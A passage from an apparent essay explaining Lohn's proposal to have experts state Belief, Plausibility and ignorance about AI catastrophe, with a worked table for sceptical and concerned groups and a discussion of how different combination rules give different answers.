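| | For catastrophe | Against catastrophe | Ignorance | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
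| Sceptical | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.1% |
| Concerned | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 25% |

These groups would agree that there is almost no direct evidence for catastrophe but disagree about how good the evidence *against* it is. Lohn offers this only as a mathematical possibility, and thinks the real groups of 2023 probably differed in how strong they found the case for catastrophe. But nobody asked them, so nobody knows how much of the gap comes from each disagreement.

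The method also requires people to say whether their evidence is independent. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and another is 20% certain. If their evidence is separate and the rest of each assessment is ignorance, Lohn calculates a combined Belief of 32%, because each expert has some reason to expect catastrophe and no reason not to. If the rest is instead evidence against catastrophe, a standard rule gives about 4%. If the experts read the same articles and judged them differently, Lohn recommends something closer to an average, which would be about 17%.

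Lohn acknowledges that getting such different and sometimes paradoxical results from different rules is a serious weakness. Experts also have less practice stating Belief and Plausibility than probabilities, and they would still be putting numbers on something they can't measure. Someone deciding how much to spend on AI safety may still need a single probability, but the three numbers don't determine how to convert them back into one. If you split each group's ignorance equally between catastrophe and no catastrophe, the probabilities in the table become about 25% and 50% instead of 0.1% and 25%.

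Lohn's proposal is most useful as a way to ask experts better questions. Policymakers would still ask for a probability, but they would also ask how strong the evidence is that a catastrophe will happen and how strong it is that one won't. A sceptic who puts the probability at 0.12% might answer that there are good reasons to expect society to keep control of AI, or only that nobody has made a convincing case that it will lose control. Evidence about safeguards could test the first answer. The second is a report of ignorance, and it is hard to see how ignorance alone could justify such a low number.
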